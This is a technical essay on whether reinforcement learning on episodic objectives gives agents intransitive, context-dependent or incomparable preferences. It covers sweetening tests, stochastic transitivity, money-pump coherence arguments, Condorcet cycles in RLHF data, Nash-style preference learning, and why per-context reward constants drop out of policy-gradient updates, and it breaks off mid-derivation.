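# Whether training on episodic objectives gives agents context-dependent, intransitive or incomparable preferences

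## Preferences in a trained agent, and the ways they can fail to fit together

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by scoring the results of its actions and adjusting it so that actions that scored well become more likely. Chess programs, walking robots and language models that operate a computer have all learned this way. Economics and philosophy have a much older theory of agents that choose well. It usually assumes that an agent's preferences fit together, meaning that the agent has a single ranking of the options that stays the same from one occasion to the next.

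Training by reward does not obviously give even a well-trained agent a single ranking of its options. The rewards usually score one bounded stretch of activity at a time, and choices in different stretches can each score well without agreeing with one another. The agent might still end up with a single ranking. But its ranking might also change with the situation, its preferences might run in a circle, or it might not rank some pairs of options at all.

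### Training on episodes

An episode is a stretch of activity with a beginning and an end, such as one game, one attempt at a maze or one conversation. At each step *t* the agent observes something, acts and receives a reward *r*ₜ. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In modern agents a neural network computes the policy, and θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, its parameters. An episodic objective is then

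J(θ) = E[*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*_T],

the expected sum of rewards in an episode whose last step is T. The expectation averages over the starting situations that training supplies, over chance in the environment, and over chance in the agent's own choices.

At each step, gradient descent estimates from a batch of episodes how J would change if each parameter changed slightly. It then moves all the parameters a short way in the direction that raises J: θ ← θ + α∇J(θ), where α is the step size. (It is called descent because programmers usually minimise −J, which is equivalent.) In effect, actions that preceded unusually high reward become more probable and the others less so.

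The objective J sums rewards within an episode and averages across episodes, but which preferences it favours depends on the rewards themselves. Suppose there are three equally common kinds of episode, each with a single choice between A and B, B and C, or C and A. If the designer gives a reward of 1 for choosing A in the first kind, B in the second and C in the third, and 0 otherwise, a policy that makes all three of these intransitive choices scores the maximum, J = 1. A policy that follows a consistent ranking can score at most 2/3. If the rewards are instead 3 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C in every episode where they are available, the best policy follows the ranking A, B, C.

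It also depends on which choices occur in training. A situation is on distribution if situations of its kind occurred in training, and off distribution otherwise. An agent that has only chosen between A and B and between B and C has never received a reward for choosing between A and C. Either choice on that pair would leave J unchanged, so what the agent does depends on how its network generalises from what it learned on other choices. Many experiments on the consistency of trained agents therefore also test generalisation.

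### What counts as a preference

An agent has a behavioural preference for X over Y if it picks X more often when offered the two, whatever goes on inside the agent. Sankaran, Derechin and Christakis (2021), in *CurmElo*, a method for ranking items from people's pairwise votes, take a rule of this kind from the economists Block and Marschak, with the threshold at 50 per cent. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, says an agent prefers X only if it would choose X deterministically, and lacks a preference whenever it chooses stochastically between the two. He uses "preference" as a technical term and does not claim that preference in the ordinary sense is only behaviour.

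An agent that chooses X six times in ten prefers X under the majority rule but has no preference under Thornley's definition. The majority rule is the more useful default for noisy agents, but a result stated under one definition does not automatically hold under the other.

Experimenters also measure the frequencies in different ways. With animals and people, they repeat the question. With a language model, they can sometimes ask only once, because the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) before it emits one. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two situations, labelled 1 and 2, was morally worse, and read off the probability of each label. The same prompt gives the same probabilities every time, so there is no sampling error. But the model computes these probabilities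 before writing out any reasoning, and it may answer differently if it reasons first.

### Rankings, cycles and gaps

Preferences are transitive if, whenever the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. For example, someone who prefers apples to pears and pears to quinces should prefer apples to quinces. If they instead prefer quinces to apples, the three preferences form a cycle, which is the clearest failure of transitivity. No assignment of numerical utilities u can represent this cycle, because it would require u(apple) > u(pear) > u(quince) > u(apple). Transitivity also fails, though less severely, if the person has no preference between apples and quinces.

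Completeness is a separate requirement that, for every pair of options, the agent prefers one, prefers the other, or is indifferent between them. A diner who can rank every dish on a menu in a single list, ties allowed, has complete preferences over the menu. Completeness rules out incomparability, also called a preferential gap, in which the agent prefers neither option but is not indifferent between them.

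Thornley's earlier post *The shutdown problem* contrasts two choices. You are indifferent between two envelopes that each hold three dollars, so adding a dollar to either one would make you prefer it. You might also be unable to choose between a career as an accountant and a career as a clown at particular salaries, but here a slightly higher salary for the clown may well leave you as undecided as before. If you had been indifferent between the careers, the raise would have made you prefer being a clown, so you were not indifferent.

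The sweetening test distinguishes indifference from incomparability. It uses two options, X and Y, between which the agent has no preference, and a slightly improved version of Y, called Y+. The tester first checks that the agent prefers Y+ to Y, since otherwise the test may show only that the agent does not care about the improvement. The tester then offers the agent X or Y+. If the agent now prefers Y+, its original lack of preference behaved like indifference. If it still has no preference, X and Y are incomparable. In Thornley's later example, an agent has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but firmly prefers mint with the chips to mint without. No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would need u(X) = u(Y) and u(X) = u(Y+), but also u(Y+) > u(Y).

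*The shutdown problem* defines indifference between two options as requiring that any improvement or worsening of either one make the agent prefer one to the other. A single improvement that leaves the agent without a preference is therefore enough to show a preferential gap, but no finite number of changes that do produce a preference can fully prove indifference.

The test can also wrongly indicate incomparability when an agent can't perceive small differences. Suppose someone can't taste the difference between 7 and 8 grams of sugar in a cup, or between 8 and 9, but prefers 9 to 7. If X is 8 grams, Y is 7 and Y+ is 9, the test classes X and Y as incomparable, even though the person chooses by sweetness alone. A larger improvement would produce a preference here, but a larger change would also produce one in many cases where there is a real preferential gap. Thornley, for example, remarks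 that he would choose the pistachio if the mint had raisins in it. We can clearly rule out blunt perception only if the gap persists under improvements well above the smallest difference the agent can detect.

### The same two options in different contexts

Preferences are context-dependent if the choice between the same two options changes with the other options available, the wording, the order or the situation. For example, an assistant has a context-dependent preference if it books whichever of the train and the plane is listed first. Wasson and colleagues tested for this with their moral dilemmas. They used 30 sets of comparisons, each covering seven kinds of wrong, and gave the model every pair in both orders. In 26 of the 30 sets, swapping the order changed the ranking of the wrongs or the places where the ranking broke down.

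Context-dependent preferences can be mistaken for indifference or for a consistent ranking. Averaged over both list orders, the assistant books the train exactly half the time, which looks like indifference even though the list order determines every choice. If the list is always alphabetical, an agent that always takes the first item will appear to have a perfectly consistent ranking from A to Z. Experimenters have to vary the order to detect this false ranking, and examine the results for each order separately to avoid mistaking context dependence for indifference.

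An agent is coherent when a single complete, transitive ranking describes its choices in every context, and approximately coherent when most of its choices fit such a ranking. An agent that ranks A over B over C in one context and C over B over A in another is therefore not coherent, even though its preferences are transitive within each context.

The definition has content only if the experimenter decides beforehand what counts as the same option. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) points out that any history of behaviour is consistent with some utility function, namely one that rates that history above every other. Similarly, if "an apple when the alternative is a pear" and "an apple when the alternative is a quince" were two different goods, the cycle of fruit preferences would disappear.

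The word "incoherent" has another meaning in recent work on AI failures. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) defines error-incoherence as the share of a model's error that comes from variance between runs rather than from a consistent bias. A model that went round the same cycle of preferences on every run would have no such variance, but its preferences would still be incoherent in the sense used here.

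### Testing choices that are noisy

Real agents seldom choose the same way every time, and so transitivity needs a version for probabilities. Write P(A,B) for the probability that the agent picks A when the choice is between A and B. Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that the majority choices form an order:

if P(A,B) ≥ ½ and P(B,C) ≥ ½, then P(A,C) ≥ ½.

Strong stochastic transitivity puts a higher floor under the last figure:

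if P(A,B) ≥ ½ and P(B,C) ≥ ½, then P(A,C) ≥ max{P(A,B), P(B,C)}.

Under the strong condition, an agent must choose a better option over any given rival at least as often as it chooses a worse option over that rival. Suppose an agent picks A over B 60 per cent of the time and B over C 70 per cent of the time. If it picks A over C 45 per cent of the time, it fails both conditions, and its majority choices form a cycle. If it picks A over C 55 per cent of the time, it passes the weak condition but fails the strong one. At 75 per cent, it passes both.

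The treatment of ties affects which agents satisfy the conditions. With "at least ½" in the formulas, an agent that tosses a fair coin over every pair satisfies both conditions, because all its probabilities are exactly ½. *Nonhuman Primates Satisfy Utility Maximization in Compliance with the Continuity Axiom*, a study in which monkeys chose between rewards of different volumes, uses "more than" throughout, which excludes such an agent. Wasson and colleagues add a separate test of decisiveness, which requires the agent to follow a single ordering at least 90% of the time on every pair.

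A score model goes further than either condition. It gives each option one number u and sets

P(A,B) = W(u_A − u_B),

where W is an increasing function with W(0) = ½. If A scores at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then the difference between A and C is at least as large as either of the smaller differences, and strong stochastic transitivity follows at once. Weak stochastic transitivity follows from strong.

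In the best-known score model, the Bradley–Terry model, W is the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Elo ratings in chess use the same curve, as does the "Boltzmann-rational" agent in machine learning, which picks options with probability proportional to e^u. These models predict an exact probability for A over C by multiplying the odds for A over B and B over C. If those probabilities are 60 per cent (odds of 1.5) and 70 per cent (odds of 2.33), the predicted odds for A over C are 3.5, or 78 per cent. The agent that picked A over C 75 per cent of the time satisfied strong stochastic transitivity but falls three points short of this prediction.

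Strong stochastic transitivity also helps reveal incomparability in noisy data. Suppose an agent picks X and Y equally often when offered both, picks Y+ over Y 95 per cent of the time, and picks Y+ over X only 52 per cent of the time. The condition requires it to pick Y+ over X at least 95 per cent of the time. A test that looks only at majority choices would miss this violation, because those choices form a consistent order with Y+ at the top.

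A score model returns a score for every option, so researchers can easily mistake its output for evidence of a ranking. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to a tournament of rock, paper and scissors gives all three the same strength and predicts even odds in every match, although the result of each match is certain. Singh and Davidov (2026) write that the assumption behind such models is rarely verified in practice and that violations are common. They have developed tests that look for cycles among the items before anyone relies on the scores. Sankaran and colleagues built a similar check into their method. They had 400 people compare made-up words in pairs, and 36 per cent of the five-letter words were involved in at least one violation of transitivity. Each word had only about 40 comparisons, so some of those violations are probably noise.

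When an agent chooses two options about equally often, sampling noise can reverse the apparent preference. If the agent has a 55 per cent probability of choosing A over B, B will still be chosen more often in about a quarter of experiments with 20 trials, so an apparent cycle may be only noise.

Pooling choices made under different rankings can make an agent look intransitive even when each ranking is transitive. Suppose an agent ranks A over B over C on a third of occasions, B over C over A on another third, and C over A over B on the rest. Its preferences are transitive on every occasion, but in the pooled data it picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two times in three. Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, objects to tests of weak stochastic transitivity because they can give the wrong answer if people have different true preferences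 or if some choices are more error-prone than others. Pooling can also create an apparent ranking. When Wasson and colleagues averaged over all versions of their dilemmas, four of the five models appeared to have a clear moral ranking, but for three of those four, the ranking matched none of the model's separate sets of choices. If an agent's preferences may depend on context, it is safer to test within each context first and then compare the rankings.

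### How much order chance produces

A finding that "most triples were transitive" means little by itself, because an agent that decided each pair by coin toss would be transitive on three-quarters of triples on average. Three options form three pairs, and each pair can go two ways, which gives eight possible patterns. Six of these are transitive orders and two are cycles.

Dechaume-Moncharmont, Freychet and colleagues (2013), in *Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive*, used this baseline. They showed 40 female fish three males, two at a time, and judged each female's preference by the time she spent near each male. Thirty-six of the females (90 per cent) had transitive preferences, compared with the 30 expected if they had chosen at random. The difference is significant (p = 0.016) but not very large.

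Larger sets of options are a much stricter test of transitivity. Among n options there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, so there are 2^(n(n−1)/2) possible patterns of choice, of which n! are perfect orders. If choices are random, the chance of a perfect order is n!/2^(n(n−1)/2), and a quarter of the triples are expected to be cyclic.

| Options | Pairs | Chance of a perfect order | Cyclic triples expected |
|---|---|---|---|
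| 3 | 3 | 75% | 0.25 |
| 4 | 6 | 37.5% | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 11.7% | 2.5 |
| 7 | 21 | 0.24% | 8.75 |
| 10 | 45 | 0.00001% | 30 |

With seven options, a perfect order is strong evidence that the agent isn't choosing at random, but an imperfect order is much less informative. If an agent with a perfect ranking reverses its choice between two neighbouring options, the result is another perfect ranking. If it instead reverses its choice between the top and bottom options, that single change creates five cyclic triples. Comparing the number of cyclic triples with the number expected from random choice is therefore a fairer test than checking only whether the order is perfect.

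The baselines assume that each choice is an independent flip of a fair coin, but there are other ways to choose at random. Rubinstein and Segal (2012) examined random procedures for choosing among three alternatives and found that these yield transitive results with fairly high probability. They conclude that a low count of cycles does not prove that the chooser has a fixed ranking and makes occasional mistakes. For example, an agent that draws a new ranking at random each morning and keeps it all day will never show a cycle within a day, even though it has no lasting preference between any two things. An experimenter would have to repeat the choices on different days to detect this.

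### A cycle as a source of loss

The traditional objection to cyclic preferences is that they expose an agent to a money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with less than it started with. In the earlier fruit cycle, which AI Impacts also uses as its example, the agent prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. Suppose it will pay a fee of 0.1 to act on each preference, and it starts with an apple and 10.0 in cash. It pays 0.1 to exchange the apple for a quince, 0.1 to exchange the quince for a pear, and 0.1 to exchange the pear for the original apple. It now has the same apple and 9.7 in cash, and nothing in its preferences prevents it from making the same trades again.

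Philosophers dispute what money pumps prove about the rationality of preferences with cycles or gaps. With a trained agent there is a more practical difficulty, because gradient descent on J responds to the loss of 0.3 only if such a series of trades comes up in training and the fees lower the reward.

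## When a cycle of choices costs an agent reward

Whether gradient descent on an episodic objective removes cyclic preferences depends on the episodes and the rewards, as some simple cases show. Many writers on advanced AI have concluded from money-pump arguments that strong optimisation will remove these preferences, because cycles waste things the agent values. That is plausible for an agent that notices its own losses.

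### The argument from waste

An early version of the argument appears in Self-Aware Systems' *agi 08 talk the basic ai drives* (2009), from the website of the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In his sense, a system is exploited if it loses resources and gets nothing it values in return. He cites the theorem that an agent is open to exploitation unless it acts as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function. His simplest example of a vulnerable agent is one with a circular preference. Omohundro (2008) also assumes that advanced systems will try to improve themselves, and expects them to make themselves rational in the process.

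Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, which presents Eliezer Yudkowsky's version of the same argument, describes an agent that prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose. Starting in Berkeley, it pays $50 for each taxi ride to the city it prefers, and after three rides it is back in Berkeley, having spent $150. Objecting to this doesn't require knowing a theorem. The agent may notice the waste and change itself, its programmers may notice it, or a reinforcement learner may get more reward when it stops repeating the cycle.

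Yudkowsky limits the claim to incoherence that can be corrected with a reasonable amount of computation, and he allows that harmless incoherence might survive. He also allows that some kind of optimisation might be strong enough to produce a very capable agent yet be sure to miss one particular incoherence, though the agent's own reasoning would also have to leave it uncorrected. Training on separate episodes might be that kind of optimisation.

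Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, identifies three main ways that coherence arguments could change a real system. Incoherent agents have an incentive to reform themselves, the process that produces agents (design or selection for success) favors more coherent ones, and coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones. In her example, an assistant program buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 a week for less than it had at $5. If it simply wants memberships, better memberships and money, but weighs them differently in each comparison, it is giving money away by its own standards.

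Gradient descent belongs to the second of these routes. Self-reform requires an agent that can find its own inconsistencies and act on them, and competition requires rivals. *Agency and Coherence* argues that gradient descent puts some pressure on a learner alone with its data to become coherent. This pressure is weaker than the learner would face among scheming, coherent rivals, but, according to the paper, enough training can make up for the difference. Grace doesn't claim that the pressure toward coherence is strong, and she points out that humans still make inconsistent choices between gambles after hundreds of thousands of years.

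For gradient descent to remove a cycle, four things have to be true:

1. Choosing in a cycle lowers the reward.
2. The reward falls within the same episode as the choices that lower it.
3. The situations in which this happens occur in training.
4. The correction carries over to other situations in which the agent would go round the cycle.

### Is a cycle a mistake at all?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objects to the inference from coherence to goals. In Grace's reconstruction, he relies on the fact that any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a creature that lies twitching on the ground maximises the function that assigns 1 to exactly those twitches and 0 to everything else. So we can't predict what an agent will do just from knowing that it maximises expected utility. A round trip doesn't prove a mistake either, since a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then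 pays to fly home may have wanted exactly that.

Richard Ngo develops the objection in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). If an agent's preferences are over whole histories of the world, no series of choices can be incoherent, since the agent may have wanted that very history. If they are over momentary states, the taxi loop is incoherent, but so are some reasonable aims. Someone might want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years, and no single moment shows whether they have succeeded. And strictly speaking, nobody returns to the same state. The traveller back in Berkeley is older and remembers the trip. Ngo adds that no coherence theorem obliges an agent to keep the same utility function over time. (He later lost confidence in his two definitions, but not in the general argument.)

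Grace replies that coherence can make some behaviour more likely without ruling anything out. She also distinguishes having consistent preferences from behaving in a way that an observer can fit a utility function to. If the twitching creature has preferences that conflict with its twitching, and can notice the conflict, it has a reason to change, even if some utility function would fit its behaviour. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* similarly accepts Shah's logic but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

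In training, the reward function determines which histories are better, which settles much of this dispute. If it subtracts taxi fares and gives no reward for sightseeing, the loop scores worse than staying in Berkeley, even though some other utility function would rank it higher. If it rewards the tour, an agent that takes the loop is doing what the designer specified.

Ngo's remark about time is harder to answer. An episodic objective doesn't require an agent to rank options the same way in every episode. Grace also gives the example of a creature that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on other days. The creature has no obvious internal pressure to change. Its owner might object after refusing to pay $13 for a red ball and then finding that the creature had bought one for $15 because it was Tuesday. But the owner's objection affects training only if the reward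 reflects it.

Defenders of the coherence argument reply that coherence needs no separate training, because a network that learns to solve problems without getting stuck learns more consistent preferences in the process. For example, a programming agent that replaces one software library with a second, the second with a third and the third with the first uses up its time and fails the task, so a reward for finished tasks penalises the loop. This is a good reason to expect an agent to pursue the goal of a long task consistently. It gives less reason to expect consistent preferences over options that no task makes the agent choose between, or consistency among the goals it adopts in different tasks.

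### One choice per episode

Suppose that each episode is a single choice and that the reward is 3 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C. Half the episodes offer A or B, and the other half offer B or C. If the agent picks A over B with probability *p* and B over C with probability *q*, then

J = ½[3*p* + 2(1 − *p*)] + ½[2*q* + (1 − *q*)] = 1.5 + ½(*p* + *q*).

The maximum is 2.5, at *p* = *q* = 1. The probability of choosing C over A does not appear in the formula, so the gradient with respect to it is zero. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A also scores 2.5.

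If a small share ε of episodes offers A or C, choosing C in those episodes earns 2 less reward than choosing A and lowers J by 2ε, or 0.002 for one such episode in a thousand. If separate parameters also control each pair, so that learning about one pair doesn't affect another, gradient descent corrects the choice between A and C about 250 times more slowly than it corrects an equally uncertain choice between A and B. It still corrects the choice between A and C because no other reward favors C over A.

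Even here, training penalises individual choices rather than the cycle they form. In each episode the agent gets one of two rewards, and its choices become transitive because the possible rewards, 3, 2 and 1, are ordered by size. Nobody could money-pump this agent during training, because it carries nothing from one choice to the next.

### Trades within one episode

Now let the agent keep what it chooses. It starts each episode with A and can pay 0.1 at any step to exchange what it holds for something else. At the end it receives 3, 2 or 1 for holding A, B or C, minus the fees it has paid. Suppose it reliably trades C for B and B for A, but also gives up A for C with probability *w* whenever it gets the chance. If the episode has time for N laps of the cycle and offers one such chance per lap, then

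J = 3 − 0.3N*w*.

With ten possible laps and *w* = ½, the agent scores 1.5 instead of 3. The derivative of the score with respect to *w* is −0.3N, so gradient descent makes the agent take the bad trade less often, and this correction is stronger in longer episodes.

A small loss can take many episodes to detect when rewards are noisy. If the reward varies by chance with a standard deviation of 3, and the agent has time for only one lap, it needs about 800 episodes with the lap and 800 without before the expected difference of 0.3 is twice its standard error. Training runs often contain far more episodes than that, but a rare cycle may not come up 800 times.

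The loss can also disappear from J if the episodes are shorter. For example, an agent might book taxis for a client whose preferences form the Berkeley cycle. Each booking is a separate episode, and the reward is the client's satisfaction with the new city minus a small penalty for the fare. Every booking earns a high reward. After three bookings the client is back in Berkeley and $150 poorer, but no episode contains the whole loop.

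Penalising the loop may still not produce a ranking. Suppose the final reward is the same for A, B and C, so that only the trading fees affect the total. The best policy is then never to trade, so the agent keeps A when offered C and keeps C when offered A. Nobody can money-pump this agent, but its preference between A and C depends on which one it already has.

Yudkowsky also applies the argument from waste to other inconsistencies, and one of them shows how training differs from a money pump. A two-digit number from 00 to 99 decides a prize. Setting A pays $1 million if the number is 90 or above, and setting B pays $5 million if it is 91 or above. The agent starts with A but, like most people, prefers B at this stage, so it pays a cent to switch. The first digit then turns out to be 9. A would now pay $1 million for certain, while B still has a one-in-ten chance of paying nothing, so the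 agent pays another cent to switch back and ends up with its original setting and two cents less.

An agent whose reward is the money it wins would unlearn this pattern mainly because J is an expected value; the two-cent loss would contribute little. Once the first digit is 9, B is worth $4.5 million on average, against $1 million for A. Gradient descent favours B at both stages. It makes the choices consistent by making the agent risk-neutral, whether or not anyone charges for the switch.

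### Three raters whose majority runs in a circle

So far the reward has put the options in order, but rewards that come from people's judgements may not. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models, raters compare pairs of responses to a prompt. The usual method fits a reward model, which gives every response a single score, and then trains the language model to produce responses with high scores.

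Suppose three raters rank three responses. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Each rater's ranking is transitive, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority choices therefore form a cycle, as an agent's changing rankings did when pooled. Social choice theorists call this a Condorcet cycle.

Whether an agent learns the majority's cycle depends on the training objective. Suppose an agent picks the better of two responses and gets a reward of 1 whenever it agrees with a randomly chosen rater. If all three pairs are equally common, following the majority every time earns 2/3 on average. A consistent ranking goes against the majority on at least one pair, so it earns at most (2/3 + 2/3 + 1/3)/3 = 5/9. Following the cycle is therefore the best policy, and gradient descent on this reward would train the agent to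 do so.

A scalar reward model can't represent the cycle. As in rock, paper, scissors, every response wins half of its comparisons overall, so the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are all equal. The model therefore predicts even odds for every pair, which gives an average log loss of 0.693. A model that could represent the cycle would reach 0.637, and more data of the same kind cannot close that gap.

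If the raters never compare A with C, the same method ranks A above B and B above C. The odds of 2 for A over B and 2 for B over C multiply to 4, so the fitted model predicts that raters will choose A over C 80 per cent of the time, although two of the three would choose C.

More generally, *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that Bradley–Terry training ranks responses as a Borda count does, in effect by their average success against the alternatives. That average loses information about individual comparisons. Our three raters produce exactly the same pairwise data as one person with cyclic preferences who makes a mistake a third of the time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot identify the different types of rater behind them, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more responses.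 It also notes that a single person's preferences can form a cycle when different attributes decide different comparisons.

How often should we expect such cycles? *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) derives a lower bound by dividing *n* responses into separate groups of three. If each group has at least a probability *c* of containing a cycle, the probability of a cycle somewhere is at least

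1 − exp(−*c*(*n* − 2)/3),

which approaches one as *n* grows. For three raters whose rankings are completely random, the exact chance of a cycle among three responses is 1 in 18. With 30 responses it is already at least 44 per cent, and with 100 at least 85 per cent. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* attributes the rise to a growing pool of annotators, but in this bound it comes from the number of responses. Adding raters makes *c* smaller and the bound weaker. Real raters also agree far more often than random ones, so the figures for random rankings probably overstate the problem.

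Language models sometimes act as the raters. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers, tests three models as judges. GPT-4o's judgements formed a cycle in 4.7 per cent of testable triples, Llama-4's in 12.2 per cent and Gemini-2.5's in 15.3 per cent. Coin tosses would give cycles in a third of testable triples. That is higher than the 25 per cent expected across all triples because the test leaves out those in which one answer wins both of the first two comparisons, which rules out a cycle. All three judges were much more consistent than chance, but their labels would still put a fair number of cycles into the training data.

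### Training on comparisons without a single score

One way to train on cyclic comparisons is to drop the score. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat training as a game between two policies, where a policy wins when raters prefer its response. The solution is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. For our three raters, that policy produces A, B and C each a third of the time. Any single response would lose to one of the others by two votes to one.

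Swamy and colleagues' algorithm trains a single agent against itself. The agent produces several outputs, a preference model compares them, and each output's reward is the share of the others that it beats. Suppose the agent currently produces A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each. Against this mixture, A wins 50 per cent of comparisons, B wins 46 per cent and C wins 54 per cent, so C becomes more common. Once C is common enough, B wins more often and becomes more common, followed by A. The policy may keep cycling, but they prove that its average over training approaches the solution.

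They tested this with three simulated groups of raters, mixed in various proportions. Each group had transitive preferences, but the population's combined preferences were cyclic. Self-play found the correct mixture of options almost exactly. An agent trained on a reward model typically settled on one option, far from the correct mixture, even though the experimenters kept updating the reward model. This is expected when the true scores are nearly equal, because a tiny error puts one option ahead and the optimised agent then chooses it almost every time.

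In another experiment, a simulated four-legged robot moved about on a plane, and the preference model compared the positions where its runs ended. Each position lost to those slightly further round the circle, so no direction was best. During training, the robot's finishing position moved round in full circles, so the agent trained on these cyclic preferences favoured different directions at different times.

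Later work has mostly developed the same approach. In Nash learning from human feedback, *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) explains, the policy π₁ solves

max over π₁, min over π₂ of E[P(y₁ preferred to y₂)],

where each policy supplies one of the two responses. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the closely related maximal lottery, a probability distribution over responses. If one response beats every other by a majority, the lottery always selects it. If none does, as *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes, the Nash solution has to mix. That paper proposes a sequential game in place of the simultaneous one.

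These methods let an agent learn from cyclic labels without giving it a cycle among its own responses. A language model assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt, which ranks the responses, perhaps with ties. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024) train this ranking directly in *REBEL*. At each step, their method changes the log-probabilities of two responses so that the difference between them shifts in proportion to the difference in reward. With a scalar reward, these shifts must add up to zero around any cycle. They say the method extends to intransitive preferences, citing Swamy and colleagues, but the resulting policy would still be a distribution over responses.

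A model can represent a cycle if it takes a pair of options as its input. It may be a separate judge or the language model itself when the prompt asks whether A or B is better, since each pair then makes a different prompt. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out that these judges take a lot of compute, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of responses. Scalar models take less compute, but they impose transitivity whether or not the data support it.

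Many developers prefer to clean the data. The pipeline behind *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of reward models, finds inconsistent regions in the labels, then corrects or down-weights labels that create cycles and contradict a trusted reward model. Labels that are all consistent with one set of distinct scores can't form a cycle, so this filter removes intransitivity before training begins. *ELSPR* (2025) filters the training data for models that act as judges, removing examples that induce non-transitive preferences. This made the judges more transitive on five datasets, but some cycles remained. If a model is consistent after such filtering, that isn't evidence that ordinary training removes cycles on its own.

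A model can also learn several rankings, none of which contains a cycle. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that the cycles researchers find in language models may come from combining such rankings, much as a majority vote among our three raters produces a cycle.

### A learner with a short memory

An agent can choose in a cycle even when every reward is an ordinary number and the losses fall in the very trials it learns from. Perepelitsa (2019), in *A model of discrete choice based on reinforcement learning under short-term memory*, proves this for a learner that remembers only its last result. The learner chooses repeatedly between two lotteries, X and Y. It has a permanent bias towards each lottery equal to that lottery's average payoff, E[X] or E[Y], and adds to this the payoff it has just received from the lottery it last chose. If it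 has just received *x* from X, the probability that it switches to Y is

1/(1 + e^(E[X] + *x* − E[Y])),

with the payoff scale set to 1. In the long run, it chooses more often the lottery that it is less likely to leave.

Three lotteries are enough to produce a cycle under this rule. The sure thing always gives a reward of 0.1. The coin gives 4 or −4 with equal probability. The long shot gives 13 one time in five and −2 otherwise, for an average of 1.

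| Choice | Chance of leaving the first | Chance of leaving the second | Share of choices for the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure thing or coin | 45.0% | 50.2% | 52.7% |
| Coin or long shot | 52.0% | 58.5% | 52.9% |
| Long shot or sure thing | 60.0% | 69.0% | 53.5% |

The learner prefers the sure thing to the coin, the coin to the long shot, and the long shot to the sure thing. Its mistake is preferring the coin to the long shot, and it earns 1 less on average each time it does so. After the long shot's usual loss of 2, it switches to the coin 73 per cent of the time. After a win of 13, it chooses the long shot again on the next trial, but it has forgotten the win by the trial after that.

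The cycle remains even though it lowers the reward in the same trial, in situations the learner meets constantly. The coherence argument therefore also assumes that the learning rule moves the agent towards higher average reward, which this rule does not reliably do. The learner does get easy comparisons right. Perepelitsa shows that it never prefers a lottery to another that stochastically dominates it, meaning that the other lottery has at least as good a chance of exceeding any given payoff.

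The cycle disappears as the learner's memory grows. When the learner averages over many past trials, its response to each lottery settles at a fixed value and its choices follow a score model. It would then choose the long shot over the coin about 88 per cent of the time. Gradient descent with small steps and large batches resembles this long-memory learner, since each update moves the parameters only slightly and many episodes contribute. With large steps and few episodes per update, recent luck has more influence. Perepelitsa's proof is about a mathematical model and doesn't show that people, animals or neural networks learn this way.

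## How training in separate contexts makes choices depend on context

Suppose an agent chooses between A and B in half of its episodes and between C and D in the other half. If the designer scores all four options on one scale, the rewards rank all of them, even options that never appear together, such as A and C. But the usual training methods adjust each choice by comparing it with the other choices available in the same situation, so the agent learns which of A and B to choose and which of C and D to choose, but not how the two pairs compare.

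### Why a constant drops out of the update

Take episodes that each consist of one choice in some context *s*, such as a menu or a prompt. The policy picks option *a* with probability π(*a*|*s*) and earns the reward *r*(*s*,*a*). Policy-gradient methods, the main family of reinforcement learning methods for language models, move the parameters in the direction

∇J = E[*r*(*s*,*a*) ∇log π(*a*|*s*)].

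Now add a constant *k* to every reward in one context. Within that context, the extra term in the expected update is

*k* Σ π(*a*|*s*) ∇log π(*a*|*s*) = *k* Σ ∇π(*a*|*s*) = *k*∇(1) = 0,

where the sums run over the options. The first step uses the fact that ∇log π equals ∇π/π, and the second uses the fact that the probabilities always add up to 1. The result doesn't depend on the design of the network or on how many parameters the contexts share. An agent that earns 1,010 for A and 1,009 for B gets the same updates, on average, as one that earns 10 and 9.

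The derivation assumes that the agent can't influence which context it faces. Suppose instead that each episode starts with two doors, one leading to A and B and the other to C and D. Adding 100 to the rewards for A and B makes the first door more attractive, and training will teach the agent to open it. Longer episodes can therefore give an agent some information about how contexts compare. But once the agent is through the door, the updates to its choice between A and B are the same as before.

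### Four options on two menus

Let A pay 10, B 9, C 5 and D 1. The agent has one adjustable number *z* for each option, called a logit, and picks each option on the menu with probability proportional to e^*z* (a softmax). The expected update to an option's logit is then

π(*a*)(*r*(*a*) − *r̄*),

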